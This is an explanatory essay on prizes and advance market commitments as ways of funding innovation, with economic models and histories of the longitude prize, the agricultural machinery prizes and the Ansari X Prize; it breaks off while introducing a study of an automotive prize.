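# Advance Market Commitments and Prizes: Paying for a Wanted Result Without Choosing Its Producer

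## Why a funder would pay for a result and leave the producer open

Prizes and advance market commitments pay for something that does not exist yet. A government, foundation or company describes the result it wants, such as a vaccine that meets a stated standard or a craft that reaches a stated altitude, and promises money to whoever delivers it. The funder does not choose the producer or the method, and it keeps its money if nobody succeeds. Britain offered a prize in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, and later that century France offered one for a way to make soda from sea salt. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the advance market commitment much later, in 2004, to encourage research on vaccines for diseases of poor countries.

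Funders tend to make such offers for goods that many people want but nobody has the job of supplying. The standard example is a vaccine for a disease of poor countries. Malaria and tuberculosis each kill more than half a million people a year, yet *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health* (Ridley, Sun and Xu, 2025) describes the commercial incentive to develop treatments for such diseases as weak. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives several reasons. The families who need the vaccine have little money, and so do their governments. Each vaccinated child also makes infection less likely for neighbours, who pay nothing for that benefit, and a family deciding whether to buy has little reason to count it. Political pressure to cut the price also builds once a vaccine exists.

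Economists use the term hold-up for what happens when a buyer uses its bargaining power to force the price down after the supplier has made an investment it cannot recover. Suppose a factory costs $200 million and will make 100 million doses over its life, at a further $1 each for materials and labour. The company needs $3 a dose to break even, and before it builds, it can refuse anything less. Once it has spent the $200 million, it does better to accept $1.50 from a large public buyer than to leave the plant idle, because that price still covers the $1 cost of making each dose. A company that expects this builds a smaller plant, or none. This can happen even when the buyer acts in good faith. A health ministry that bargains hard over a life-saving product is doing its job, but the harm comes later, when nobody develops the next product.

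The problem extends beyond vaccines to old, off-patent drugs. A company that paid for clinical trials to find a new use for one would have to sell it at the same price as competitors that had paid for no trials. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) cites an estimate that the missing research on such drugs is worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion.

### The instruments

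Push funding pays for work in progress, whether or not it succeeds, while pull funding pays only when somebody delivers a specified result. Most of the instruments below are forms of pull funding, though some contracts mix the two.

| Instrument | What triggers the money | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant (push) | The start or progress of the work | A researcher or organisation the funder has selected |
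| Prize | Meeting a stated goal, or placing best in a contest; a fixed sum, not tied to later sales | Any eligible entrant |
| Milestone payment | Completion of one stage of development | Whoever completes the stage, sometimes from a preselected group |
| Advance market commitment (AMC) | Sale of units of a product which, when the funder made its binding promise, did not exist or had no production capacity | Any supplier that meets the specification |
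| Advance purchase agreement | Terms vary; under an offtake agreement, common in energy and carbon removal, delivery | One named supplier |
| Prepurchase | The signing of the contract, before delivery; the buyer bears the risk of failure | The supplier the buyer has chosen |
| Subscription payment | Each year of access to a product, whatever quantity the buyer uses | The supplier of that product |
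| Patent | Sales to customers, at a price above the cost of production | The inventor who qualifies for the exclusive right |

An AMC usually sets two prices. Donors add a subsidy, the top-up, to the ordinary price of each early unit, which lets the supplier recover its investment. In exchange, the supplier agrees to keep selling at a capped price, the tail price, after the top-up runs out. In Kremer and Glennerster's version, the cap is close to the cost of making one more dose, so that poor countries can keep buying after donors stop paying.

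Writers use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, found the line between prizes and AMCs "somewhat fuzzy". Typically, they say, a prize is a lump sum aimed at invention, while an AMC pays per unit and is aimed at production. Writers also use "AMC" for deals with chosen companies. Ridley and colleagues give Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of an AMC, although the US government signed its contracts with particular developers. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for More Pull Financing* treats advance purchase agreements and AMCs together, as two ways of offering innovators a path to profit. That is reasonable when the buyer pays on delivery, but when the buyer pays in advance and cannot get its money back, the contract works much more like a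 grant.

Unlike a contract with a named supplier, an AMC commits the funder to a specification and a price without naming who will supply the product. A company the funder has never heard of can qualify, and so can a second or third company with a better product. No company has a customer until its product meets the specification. Under a contract with a named supplier, the funder may have already spent the money when a rival offers a better product.

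Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that a funder who can identify the best firm in advance does better to contract with it directly. The funder then doesn't have to compensate firms for the risk of losing to a competitor or pay several teams to do the same work, and it can coordinate the work. Hold-up is no reason to prefer an AMC in this case, because a binding contract with a single company can also fix the price before the factory is built. The argument for leaving the producer open rests instead on what the funder does not know.

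### What the funder does not know

A firm with a candidate drug knows more about the drug's prospects than any foundation does, because it has seen the early data and knows how good its own staff are. A firm seeking a grant has good reason to sound optimistic, and once it has the money, the funder will struggle to tell bad luck from lack of effort. Failure is common even among drugs that reach clinical trials. Ridley and colleagues report that 23% of infectious-disease drugs that enter Phase II, the mid-stage trials, go on to win US approval, as do 59% of those that enter Phase III. The worst known case in this field is a malaria vaccine programme of the US Agency for International Development, which spent about $60 million in push funding. Researchers diverted grant money and faced indictments for theft and conspiracy, and the project director pleaded guilty to accepting kickbacks.

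A funder that pays only for success does not have to judge which firms have good prospects or whether they are working hard. Firms with poor prospects have no reason to apply, because they expect to collect nothing, and firms that take part have no reason to slack off.

Sayed and Snyder, in an early draft, calculate the value of this sorting. In their model, each firm privately knows its cost and its chance of success, and it enters if the up-front payment, plus its chance of success times the reward, at least covers its cost. A grant of $10 million attracts every firm whose cost is below $10 million, however unlikely it is to succeed. A reward attracts firms whose cost is low relative to their chance of success. Suppose that half of all firms have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, with the same spread of costs in both groups. If a funder that already gives grants makes them slightly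 larger, the new entrants will have an average chance of success of 30%. If it instead puts the same expected sum into a reward for success, it will attract as many new entrants, but five out of six will come from the 50% group, and the average chance across all the new entrants will be about 43%.

Sayed and Snyder use this to show that, outside extreme cases, the cheapest way to reach a given chance of success always includes some pull funding. Pull alone is not always cheapest in their model, because it pays low-cost firms that are likely to succeed far more than they needed. A funder that wants near certainty must also attract firms with long odds, which would take an enormous reward, so pure push would be cheaper for it than pure pull. Pure pull is cheaper when there are many potential firms and the target is modest. The model leaves out fraud, which would favour pull, and shortage of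 cash, which would favour push.

All of this assumes that the funder can define success. Clancy and colleagues suggest choosing a funding instrument by asking whether the funder can describe the problem, specify a solution, and identify the most capable performers. Prizes and AMCs fit best when the funder can do the first two but not the third. A grant can have a goal as broad as "work to improve pandemic preparedness", but a prize needs something closer to a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. For some problems, nobody can yet specify such a target. The paper's example is AI safety, where a funder may see the danger clearly without knowing how to test whether a system is safe.

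The economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983). Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit him with the first formal treatment of how unequal knowledge should guide the choice among them. Their own comparison starts with a funder that knows the cost and value of every project. Such a funder should choose the best projects and pay for them on delivery out of general taxation. Patents do worse because they reward the inventor through a high price, which turns customers away. If a pill costs $1 to make and sells for $20, a patient willing to pay $10 goes without it, even though $10 would more than cover the cost of making it.

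Wright concluded that the case for patents grows stronger the less accurately a funder can determine an invention's value and cost. A firm seeking a patent loses its own money if it misjudges the market, so it uses what it knows without anyone having to extract that knowledge. The invention's users pay for it, which seems fair for products such as computer games. A prize requires the funder to know what the invention is worth, but not who can make it or how. A research contract requires the funder to know more, because it has to find the efficient firm, usually by negotiation, but it also lets the funder decide how many firms work on the problem.

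A patent, like a prize, is a pull incentive, because the inventor earns nothing until there is something to sell. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, observe that most economic models treat winning a patent as winning a prize equal to the expected profits. For a vaccine for poor countries, those profits are close to zero, because they depend on what buyers can pay, which is a bad guide to the number of lives saved. The funder can roughly estimate the vaccine's value from the deaths and illness it would prevent, but has little idea which laboratory will succeed. Wright's reasoning favours a prize under these conditions.

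The difficulty is deciding how large the reward should be. Shavell and van Ypersele, in a paper first published in 2001, identify the information needed to set rewards as the main problem with them. They still conclude that patents have no fundamental advantage over rewards, and that letting inventors choose between the two is better than patents alone. They allow for rewards that depend on sales, and an AMC is a version of this. The link to sales matters because a product can pass every technical test and still be one that nobody wants to use. Under an AMC, a vaccine that no country orders earns nothing, and asking countries to pay part of the price makes this a stricter test of demand.

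The theory fits actual prizes only loosely, because it mostly treats a prize as a replacement for a patent. Of the 21 prizes whose terms Brennan and colleagues list, only four required the winner to hand over the intellectual property. In the others, a winner could collect the prize and also profit from the patent.

When a funder pays only for success, someone else must finance the work. Clancy and colleagues stress that private firms borrow or raise equity at higher rates than governments do, and that the gap compounds with time. A promise of $100 million in eight years costs a government that borrows at 4% about $73 million in today's money, but it is worth about $47 million to a company whose investors want 10%. A small firm or university laboratory may not be able to raise the money at all, even if it has the best idea.

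For this reason few economists propose pull funding alone. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the first AMC, present it as a supplement to grants. Ridley and colleagues fitted a model to particular diseases. For malaria, where funders now rely almost entirely on push funding, they recommend a reward of about $2 billion alongside some push funding. For tuberculosis, which has a moderate commercial market, they prefer that the funder refund part of the trial's cost only if the drug fails, provided late-stage testing costs less than $1 billion, because a successful drug would pay for itself. Their model has a single firm with known testing costs, so it reveals little about how much competition an open offer would bring.

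### When a supplier takes part

A supplier looking at a pull offer compares what it can expect to collect with what it has still to spend. It takes part if

*chance of technical success × chance of winning if successful × chance of being paid as promised × discounted reward > remaining cost.*

Suppose a company estimates that it has a 0.2 chance of making the product work, a 0.5 chance of winning if it does, and a 0.9 chance of then being paid as promised. With a $100 million reward, the company can expect 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $100 million = $9 million, before discounting. If the work will cost $12 million, the company stays away, even though the reward is more than eight times the cost. Its reservation price, the lowest reward at which it would take part, is about $133 million. If the funder pays eight years after the company spends the money, and the company discounts at 10% a year, the expected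 $9 million is worth $4.2 million and the reservation price rises to about $286 million.

As a product matures, the offer's value changes most because the chance of technical success changes. With the other terms unchanged and no discounting, the offer is worth $10.4 million at the Phase II approval chance of 23%, which is still too little. At the Phase III chance of 59%, it is worth $26.6 million, though the remaining trial may also cost more. Technical maturity also mattered under a 2007 American law that required fuel suppliers to blend growing volumes of biofuel, which amounted to guaranteed demand. Ethanol from corn, a mature process, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and it fell so far short that the government repeatedly cut the required volumes. Clancy and colleagues attribute the difference to how mature the two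 technologies were when the law took effect.

Removing all doubt about payment would raise what the company expects to receive only from $9 million to $10 million, but lowering the chance of payment to 0.5 would cut it to $5 million. A vague specification can create doubt because it lets the funder declare that a product fell short and keep the money, and a court may be unable to overrule that decision. This is hold-up again, but by the funder. Gallini and Scotchmer raised this concern about vaccine prizes in particular, since a funder can easily invent reasons to withhold a prize. Public budgeting can also create doubt. US agencies generally cannot hold money past the period for which Congress provided it, so an AMC that might pay out in ten years may need an outside body to keep the funds.

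When a company decides whether to enter, the only costs that count are those it has not yet paid. A rival that already owns a suitable plant and needs to spend only $5 million more would accept the offer that the first company turned down. A $4 million grant would bring the first company in too, by cutting its remaining cost to $8 million, as long as discounting did not reduce the expected reward below that amount. Sales in richer countries could also bring it in. If a working product would earn $20 million there, whether or not it won the reward, the company's expected income would rise by 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, to $13 million, and it would enter.

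Raising the reward may not attract the first company, because a bigger reward also attracts more rivals. If doubling it to $200 million halves each company's chance of winning, the reward is worth 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.9 × $200 million to the first company, which is still $9 million, and the company stays away. The funder may be content with that, because it cares whether anyone succeeds. Five companies with independent chances of 0.2 give it a 67% chance of at least one success. If all five depend on the same scientific assumption, though, they may fail together, and the chance could be as low as 20%, the same as with one company.

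## Two long-running British prizes: longitude at sea and farm machinery

Advocates of prizes often cite the British Parliament's longitude reward of 1714. Settling it took almost sixty years, and the difficulties were financing the work and judging whether the result was good enough.

Sailors could find their latitude from the height of the sun or stars. To find longitude, they also needed to know the time at some distant place. The Earth turns through 15 degrees an hour, so if the sun reaches its highest point over a ship one hour after it did so over London, the ship is 15 degrees west of London. A clock that kept London time throughout the voyage would be enough, but in 1714 no clock could do that on a rolling ship in changing temperatures. Another method used the moon, which moves against the stars. A sailor could measure the moon's distance from a particular star and work out the time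 in London from a table of the moon's predicted positions. This lunar-distance method needed much better tables than anyone then had.

Parliament knew of several such methods, which the preamble to its Act describes as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice" (extract in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*). It left the choice of method open and set three rewards by accuracy, listed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*. The last column of the table converts each accuracy limit into the clock error that would produce it.

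| Reward | Largest error allowed | In geographical miles | As a clock error |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree | 60 | 4 minutes |
| £15,000 | two thirds of a degree | 40 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| £20,000 | half a degree | 30 | 2 minutes |

The top longitude reward came to more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), a review from the American Institute of Physics. To win it, an inventor had to show the required accuracy on a voyage to the West Indies. For a clock, that meant gaining or losing no more than about three seconds a day on a six-week passage. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", which Parliament did not define.

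### Thirty years of grants

The Act named a group of officials and experts, the Commissioners of Longitude, to judge proposals. They did not meet formally for 23 years. They turned down more than a hundred poor proposals one by one, as Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) recounts. They finally met in 1737 because of a sea clock by John Harrison, a clockmaker from Barrow-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire.

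Harrison had come to London some years earlier and consulted Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal. Halley advised him to look for money elsewhere before approaching the Commissioners, according to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*, and Harrison found enough to build his first sea clock. History Today's *Longitude* reports documents suggesting that the clock reached Lisbon on its trial voyage with an error far too large to win the prize, although the trial was long considered a success. That would explain why Harrison then declined to compete and spent another 24 years on research.

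The Commissioners paid for much of that research. Parliament had given them a small budget for experiments as well as the power to award the large prize, and they began making grants to Harrison at their first meeting. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Navy Office accounts of monies issued for the development of longitude instruments* describes an account from January 1765 that puts total spending on longitude experiments at £8,500 by then, including several payments to Harrison between 1737 and 1764.

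This was push funding, and Works in Progress argues that it mattered more than the prize. The essay notes that the Commissioners waited 23 years for a worthy competitor, and that Tobias Mayer, the German mathematician who produced the first adequate lunar tables, was not yet born when Parliament made its offer. Mayer sent his results to Britain only after his friends kept urging him to. The argument is weaker for Harrison. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude found* says he came to London looking for support and the promised rewards, so the prize probably helped to draw him in. But it could not support him for thirty years, and no private investor would have waited that long.

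### Two voyages and a new set of conditions

Harrison's fourth timekeeper, finished in 1759, was a large watch quite unlike his earlier clocks. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, it reached Jamaica in January 1762 with an error of five seconds, after correction for the steady rate at which it gained or lost time. That amounts to about a mile, and the Act allowed 30 miles.

The Commissioners, by now known as the Board of Longitude, wrote in their minutes, now online at the Cambridge Digital Library, that the trials so far "have not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea". They asked for a second voyage and granted Harrison £2,500 for an invention of "considerable Utility to the Public". In 1763 Parliament also offered him £5,000 if he would explain the watch in full and supervise workmen in making copies, according to an AbeBooks bookseller's description of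 that year's Act.

For the second trial, the Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to establish the island's longitude by observation. Harrison's son William followed with the watch in March 1764. The Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude* gives the watch's error on arrival as 34.4 seconds, and the Naval Historical Society of Australia gives 38.4. Both are less than a third of the permitted two minutes, and the Board agreed that the watch had kept time well within the limit.

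The Board still did not pay the £20,000. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison*, it instead offered Harrison £7,500 once he had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers for public use, and a further £10,000 once other timekeepers had been made and had proved accurate to half a degree. With the £2,500 he already had, this came to £20,000, but half of it now depended on whether the watch could be copied.

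Harrison took the watch apart and explained it under oath to six experts and Maskelyne. He finished on 22 August 1765, according to *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, the 1767 pamphlet he wrote to attack Maskelyne's conduct and the Board's. He received the £7,500 in October. Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, tested the reassembled watch at Greenwich and reported that it gained nearly 20 seconds a day. Uncorrected, that gain would put a ship about three and a half degrees out over six weeks. A navigator can correct for a steady gain, but Maskelyne concluded that taking the watch apart and reassembling it had changed its rate, which Harrison had said would not happen.

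The London watchmaker Larcum Kendall began a copy of Harrison's watch in 1767, and by March 1770 it was on trial at Greenwich. Harrison appealed to George III without waiting for the Board to be convinced, and in 1773, when he was 80, Parliament voted him £8,750. According to the bookseller's description, he received £22,000 over 35 years, including grants. James Cook carried Kendall's copy on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, and it performed well. This was the best evidence that others could make such a watch, and it came after Parliament had paid.

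### Was Harrison cheated?

Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995) made Harrison famous. According to the exhibition review *The quest for longitude*, Sobel cast him as a misunderstood hero and Maskelyne as the leader of a hostile establishment. The story has had some influence on policy, and in 2014 a British prize for a test to curb antibiotic resistance took the longitude prize's name.

Harrison had no scientific standing, but the Board's records contradict the story that he was ignored. The Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* explains that the Commissioners worked openly with him for more than two decades before they quarrelled. He was also the first person they funded.

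Harrison's complaint about the money is harder to dismiss. Parliament had required a single voyage within a numerical limit of error, and by 1764 everyone agreed that the watch had met the limit. The demand for copies came afterwards, when Harrison had spent most of his working life on the project and could not take it elsewhere. One of his judges, Maskelyne, preferred the lunar-distance method. According to a note among the papers at Greenwich, Board members could not collect rewards for their own longitude discoveries. Maskelyne therefore could not win a prize himself, but he could still have favoured the method he had spent years testing.

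The Board's case rests on the phrase "practicable and useful". An article by Oxford University Press (2017) says the Board's members wanted to know whether Harrison could explain the watch to other makers, whether moderately competent makers could produce it in reasonable numbers at a reasonable cost, and whether a single watch had simply done well by chance. These were sensible questions to ask on behalf of a navy with hundreds of ships, because a watch that only one elderly man could make would have equipped only one ship at a time. In the early nineteenth century, long after Harrison's death, many captains still could not afford a chronometer, as such timekeepers came to be called. According to Works in Progress, "discover" in the Act's title also meant "disclose", and the rewards were partly meant to bring secrets into the open.

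The Board was right to want a method that others could use, but it should have said so before the trial. If the Act had promised half the money for a successful voyage and half for a successful copy, Harrison would have known in the 1730s that he needed a design other people could build. Instead he passed the only test Parliament had specified and then learned there was another. This is the hold-up by the funder that Gallini and Scotchmer warned of, although the Board seems to have acted more from fear of paying for a failure than from a wish to save money. Parliament appears to have drawn a similar lesson. In 1774 it repealed the earlier Acts, halved the rewards and set out the required trials in great detail. According to *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), the Board came to rely on long tests at Greenwich as well as voyages.

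Because the Board left the method open, it got a second solution, the lunar-distance method. Had it funded only astronomers or only clockmakers, it would have had just one. In 1765 Parliament rewarded the lunar method too, with £3,000 for Mayer's widow, according to Weapons and Warfare, and a payment to the mathematician Leonhard Euler. Mayer's tables were accurate to about half a degree. From 1766 Maskelyne published the annual *Nautical Almanac*, which gave sailors the moon's predicted positions and spared them the hardest calculations. The tables were far cheaper than a watch and could not break down, though the method still took skill and a clear sky.

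### Patents alongside the prize

Inventors seeking a prize under the 1714 Act could also take out patents. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers and found that they patented often. Burton and Nicholas argue that the prize attracted key inventors, the progress payments let them invest in research, and patents encouraged them to disclose what they had found.

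The later chronometer makers John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw used both patents and prizes. Arnold's 1782 patent covered an improved escapement, the part that controls how a watch releases its power. Earnshaw claimed that Arnold had seen the idea in another watchmaker's shop. The Board eventually rewarded both men with £3,000 and had them explain their designs. The patent put the invention on record, but it also led to a dispute between the two makers that lasted for decades.

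It is less clear how much the Board's money changed. Nicholas (2015), in *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, an earlier draft of the same study, reported that the timing of progress payments had no systematic influence on entry or patents, and that patenting rose after the Board had closed, as makers refined the chronometer. The belief that grants were decisive therefore rests mainly on Harrison's career. Britain had one Board and one prize, so nobody can say with much confidence when a good sea watch would have appeared without them. Spain, the Dutch Republic and France had offered longitude prizes earlier without success, but clockmakers then had a century less progress to build on.

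### A century of prizes for farm machinery

A single prize gives economists almost nothing to compare, but the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered hundreds, at shows it held in a different town each year. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011; revised 2012) uses the Society's records to estimate the effects of prizes. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the Society made 1,986 awards.

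A year before each show, the Society published a list of what it wanted and what it would pay. In 1856, for example, it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that could economically replace the plough or the spade. Its engineers tested entries under working conditions. They ran reapers on farms at harvest time, and they used an instrument invented by the Society's consulting engineer to measure the force needed to pull a plough. Judges withheld prizes when nothing was good enough. In 1877 the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, and the judges rejected every entry, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. McCormick won the medal a year later with an improved machine.

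Brunt and colleagues sorted the entries into 12 categories, such as ploughs and harvesting machinery. They also searched the titles of more than 900,000 British patents for related inventions. Since many patents are worthless, they made a separate count of those whose owners had paid a £50 fee to keep them in force beyond the third year. They then estimated an equation of this form:

*expected entrants in a category = exp(a × log of prize money + b × medals + category effect + year effect + category trend)*

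The category effect accounts for some machines always attracting more inventors than others. The year effect removes anything that moved all categories together, such as a farming depression, and the trend allows for a category's gradual rise or decline. The estimates therefore come from comparing the same category in years when the Society offered more and in years when it offered less. A coefficient *b* of 0.426 for gold medals, for instance, means that one more gold medal multiplies the expected number of entrants by exp(0.426), or 1.53.

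Even so, the Society might have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already active. Brunt and colleagues address this problem by using a timetable that the Society adopted in 1855. From 1856 to 1872, the Society offered prizes for three groups of machines in turn: machines for tillage and drainage, for growing and harvesting crops, and for preparing crops and animal feed. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle on its own. The table gives their main estimates, with separate effects for money and gold medals.

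| Outcome | Years | Doubling the prize money | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 1839–1939 | +7% | +53% |
| Entrants | 1856–1872 | +12% | +144% |
| Patents | 1839–1939 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Patents | 1856–1872 | less than +1% | +16% |
| Patents kept in force | 1856–1872 | no clear effect | +23% |

The finding that prize money increased the number of entrants is well supported, since it holds in every period the study covers. The effect on patents appears only during the years of the fixed timetable. The comparison is cleanest in those years, but they also have the least data, with 159 observations, each covering one category in one year.

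Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than money. They may be right, but their own tables give some reason for caution. The Society usually offered money and gold medals together, so the two effects are hard to separate. In the timetable years, holding money constant cuts the estimated effect of a gold medal on entrants from 144% to about 11%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is large again when they control for the previous year's entries and attendance instead of year effects. The estimated effect on patents falls only from 16% to 12%. But the Society announced just 16 gold medals in the whole century, and although the timetable fixed when each group of machines would compete, it did not necessarily determine where the Society offered a medal.

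The size of the money prizes seems to have mattered little. Over the full century, doubling the number of money prizes in a category brought in 23% more entrants, while raising their average value brought in slightly fewer. The prizes were small, at about a third of the price of a winning machine. Manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winners did not recover the cost of competing.

Entrants competed for the medal because winning helped them sell machines, so their financial reward came from customers rather than the Society. The typical show drew about 100,000 visitors, and farmers trusted the Society's tests. This reliance on sales limits how far the result applies to other goods. A medal is a cheap incentive when customers are ready to buy the winning product, but a firm with a vaccine for people who cannot pay would gain very little from one.

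### What the patent counts leave open

More patents in the year of a show need not mean more invention. Exhibitors risked being copied, so some may have patented machines they would otherwise have kept secret. Others could have held back a finished machine until the year its category was scheduled. The timetable makes the comparison cleaner, but it also made such delays easier. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Other errors understate the shows' effect, because the estimates miss unpatented inventions and patents from the years before or after a show.

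Prizes might also have moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed category. Prizes made no clear difference to the odds of changing, and in 2011 Brunt and colleagues concluded that redirected effort could not explain the rise in patents. They were more guarded in the abstract of the 2012 version, where they allowed that redirected effort explains part of the increase.

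Perhaps Brunt and colleagues' most surprising result is that a gold medal in the timetable years came with 36% more lasting patents among inventors who never entered a competition. They suggest that inventors everywhere learned from the prize list which machines farmers wanted. If so, counting only entrants understates a prize's effect. The same pattern would appear, though, if the Society had given its few gold medals to fields where interest was already growing.

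### Khan's case against historical prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan is much more critical of prizes. Khan (2014), in *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, compared nineteenth-century prize winners with patentees and found that the winners typically came from more privileged classes. Awards were largely unpredictable and unrelated to an invention's commercial success. If inventors cannot tell what the judges will reward, even a large prize gives them little reason to work.

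Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, examined several thousand prizes from the London society now called the Royal Society of Arts, which long refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell generally patented it instead of seeking a prize. The society eventually called its own efforts "futile" and turned to lobbying for a better patent system.

Works in Progress sees the ban on patented inventions as good targeting. The Society of Arts did not want to pay for things that the market would reward anyway. It gave awards for a lifeboat, for a magnetic device that kept metal dust out of needle grinders' lungs, and for a machine to replace the children who climbed chimneys. Poor sales are weak evidence of what such inventions were worth, since the people they helped could seldom pay. This is a fair defence of particular awards, but it does not support the Society's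 larger claim to have promoted industry, a claim its own members gave up.

Khan's charge of favouritism does not fit these two cases well. The Board's largest payments went to a provincial clockmaker. At the agricultural shows, winners lived 114 miles away on average, and objections to the competitions came from established manufacturers, who called them an "undue stimulus to competition". Entry cost an outsider five shillings, while a mid-century patent could cost £120 in England alone.

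Khan has a stronger case on targeting. The Board had a well-chosen problem but an incomplete test. The Agricultural Society's timetable took each group of machines in turn, regardless of need, and by the 1870s the Society partly blamed the timetable for slow progress in some fields. It went back to choosing targets by judgement, which probably served farmers better but makes the effect of its prizes harder to measure.

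The evidence linking these prizes to market value is mixed. Nearly two thirds of the inventions on a later historian's list of important farm machinery appear in the Agricultural Society's records, so good machines did turn up. But Brunt and colleagues could match only 22% of winning inventions to a patent, against 17% of losing ones, a small gap if judges were picking the most valuable machines. Khan notes that the longitude prize was never paid out. This is strictly true, since Harrison's money came in grants, under later terms and by a special vote of Parliament. But both the Board of Longitude and the Agricultural Society let inventors collect a reward and keep a patent, while Khan's clearest evidence of prizes failing to attract valuable inventions comes from a society that made inventors choose between the two.

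## Prizes for private spaceflight, driverless vehicles and a Moon landing

By the late nineteenth century, patents and grants had largely replaced prizes as ways of paying for invention. The American space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis helped bring prizes back. In 1994, according to CBS News, he read about the Orteig Prize, the $25,000 that Charles Lindbergh won in 1927 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Two years later he announced his own prize for private spaceflight. The US Defense Department began holding contests for driverless vehicles in 2004, and in 2007 Google funded a prize for landing on the Moon.

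### The Ansari X Prize

To win Diamandis's prize, a privately financed team had to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres, bring them back safely, and repeat the flight in the same craft within two weeks. A later rule change, described in daviddarling.info's *Ansari X prize*, let a pilot fly alone with ballast in place of the two passengers. Diamandis (2009) explains in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs* that he asked for three seats so that the winner would have something to sell afterwards. He chose a short flight into space because reaching orbit takes about fifty times as much energy, and he thought an orbital prize might have gone unwon. The rules let teams choose their own engine and launch method.

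When Diamandis announced the $10 million prize in May 1996, he had no money to pay it. Companies did not want their logos on a rocket that might explode. In 2002 he took out insurance instead, according to GeekWire. For a lump sum of $1.3 million and $50,000 a month, XL Specialty Insurance agreed to pay the $10 million if anyone won before the end of 2004. The prize was named after the Ansari family, technology entrepreneurs from Texas, whose pledge of $1.75 million covered the lump sum.

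The premiums came to about $3 million at most, so the insurer would make money, before its own expenses, if the chance of a win was below about 30%. Experts it consulted at the aircraft makers Boeing and McDonnell Douglas thought the feat practically impossible in any reasonable time, according to Marginal Revolution's *Funding the X-Prize* (2007).

Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, reports that only three made a test flight and only one attempted to win. The aircraft designer Burt Rutan's team made that attempt, with money from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Their rocket plane, SpaceShipOne, reached 112 kilometres on its second qualifying flight on 4 October 2004, five days after the first and less than three months before the insurance expired.

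### Why teams spent more than they could win

Rutan's team spent about $30 million to win $10 million, according to Kay, so a supplier that compared only the prize with its costs would not have entered. CBS News put Allen's spending at more than $20 million. All 26 teams together spent over $100 million, according to Scientific American.

The winner did have technology to sell. In the week of the first qualifying flight, the British businessman Richard Branson agreed to license it for a space tourism company, Virgin Galactic. SpaceNews' *Licensing the Technology To Develop The World's First Commercial Space Tourism Operator* gives the deal's value as up to $21.5 million over fifteen years, depending on how many ships Virgin built. Added to the prize, that maximum would just about cover $30 million. But SpaceShipOne was still a poor investment, because Allen had committed his money years before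 Branson signed, and income spread over fifteen years is worth much less than the same sum up front.

Diamandis thinks the prize attracted money from backers who weren't seeking an ordinary return. Some came from corporate sponsors who wanted publicity. Some was what he calls "ego money", which rich people might otherwise spend on putting their name on a building or entering a yacht race. Allen fits this description. Rutan later said, according to The Space Review, that Allen never complained about the programme spending too much. Allen also made his agreement with Rutan before Diamandis had secured the full $10 million, so he can't have been relying on the prize to recover his costs.

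Diamandis also observes that entrants are optimists who expect to succeed for less than the prize and then persuade themselves to spend more. Because only the remaining cost matters at each stage, the later spending can be sensible even for a team that would have done better not to enter.

Advocates present this extra spending as a benefit. Diamandis claims that a well-designed prize typically leads teams to spend 10 to 40 times its value. The Ansari figures give a ratio of about 10, but most of the teams included in them never flew anything. The ratio also doesn't show how the money would have been used without the prize. Rutan was already looking at ways to reach space in the mid-1990s, and Allen might have paid for a spacecraft anyway.

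The losers bore much of the cost. Seven of the nine entrants for the Orteig Prize spent more than $25,000 trying to win it, according to a second article in Scientific American, and six men died in the attempts. The X Prize organisers later wished they had offered second and third prizes, according to the same article.

### A car prize studied from the inside

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) compared the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize with economists' models and policymakers' claims. The prize offered $10 million for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. While the competition was running, the researchers watched the main events, interviewed organisers and teams, and surveyed the entrants several times.

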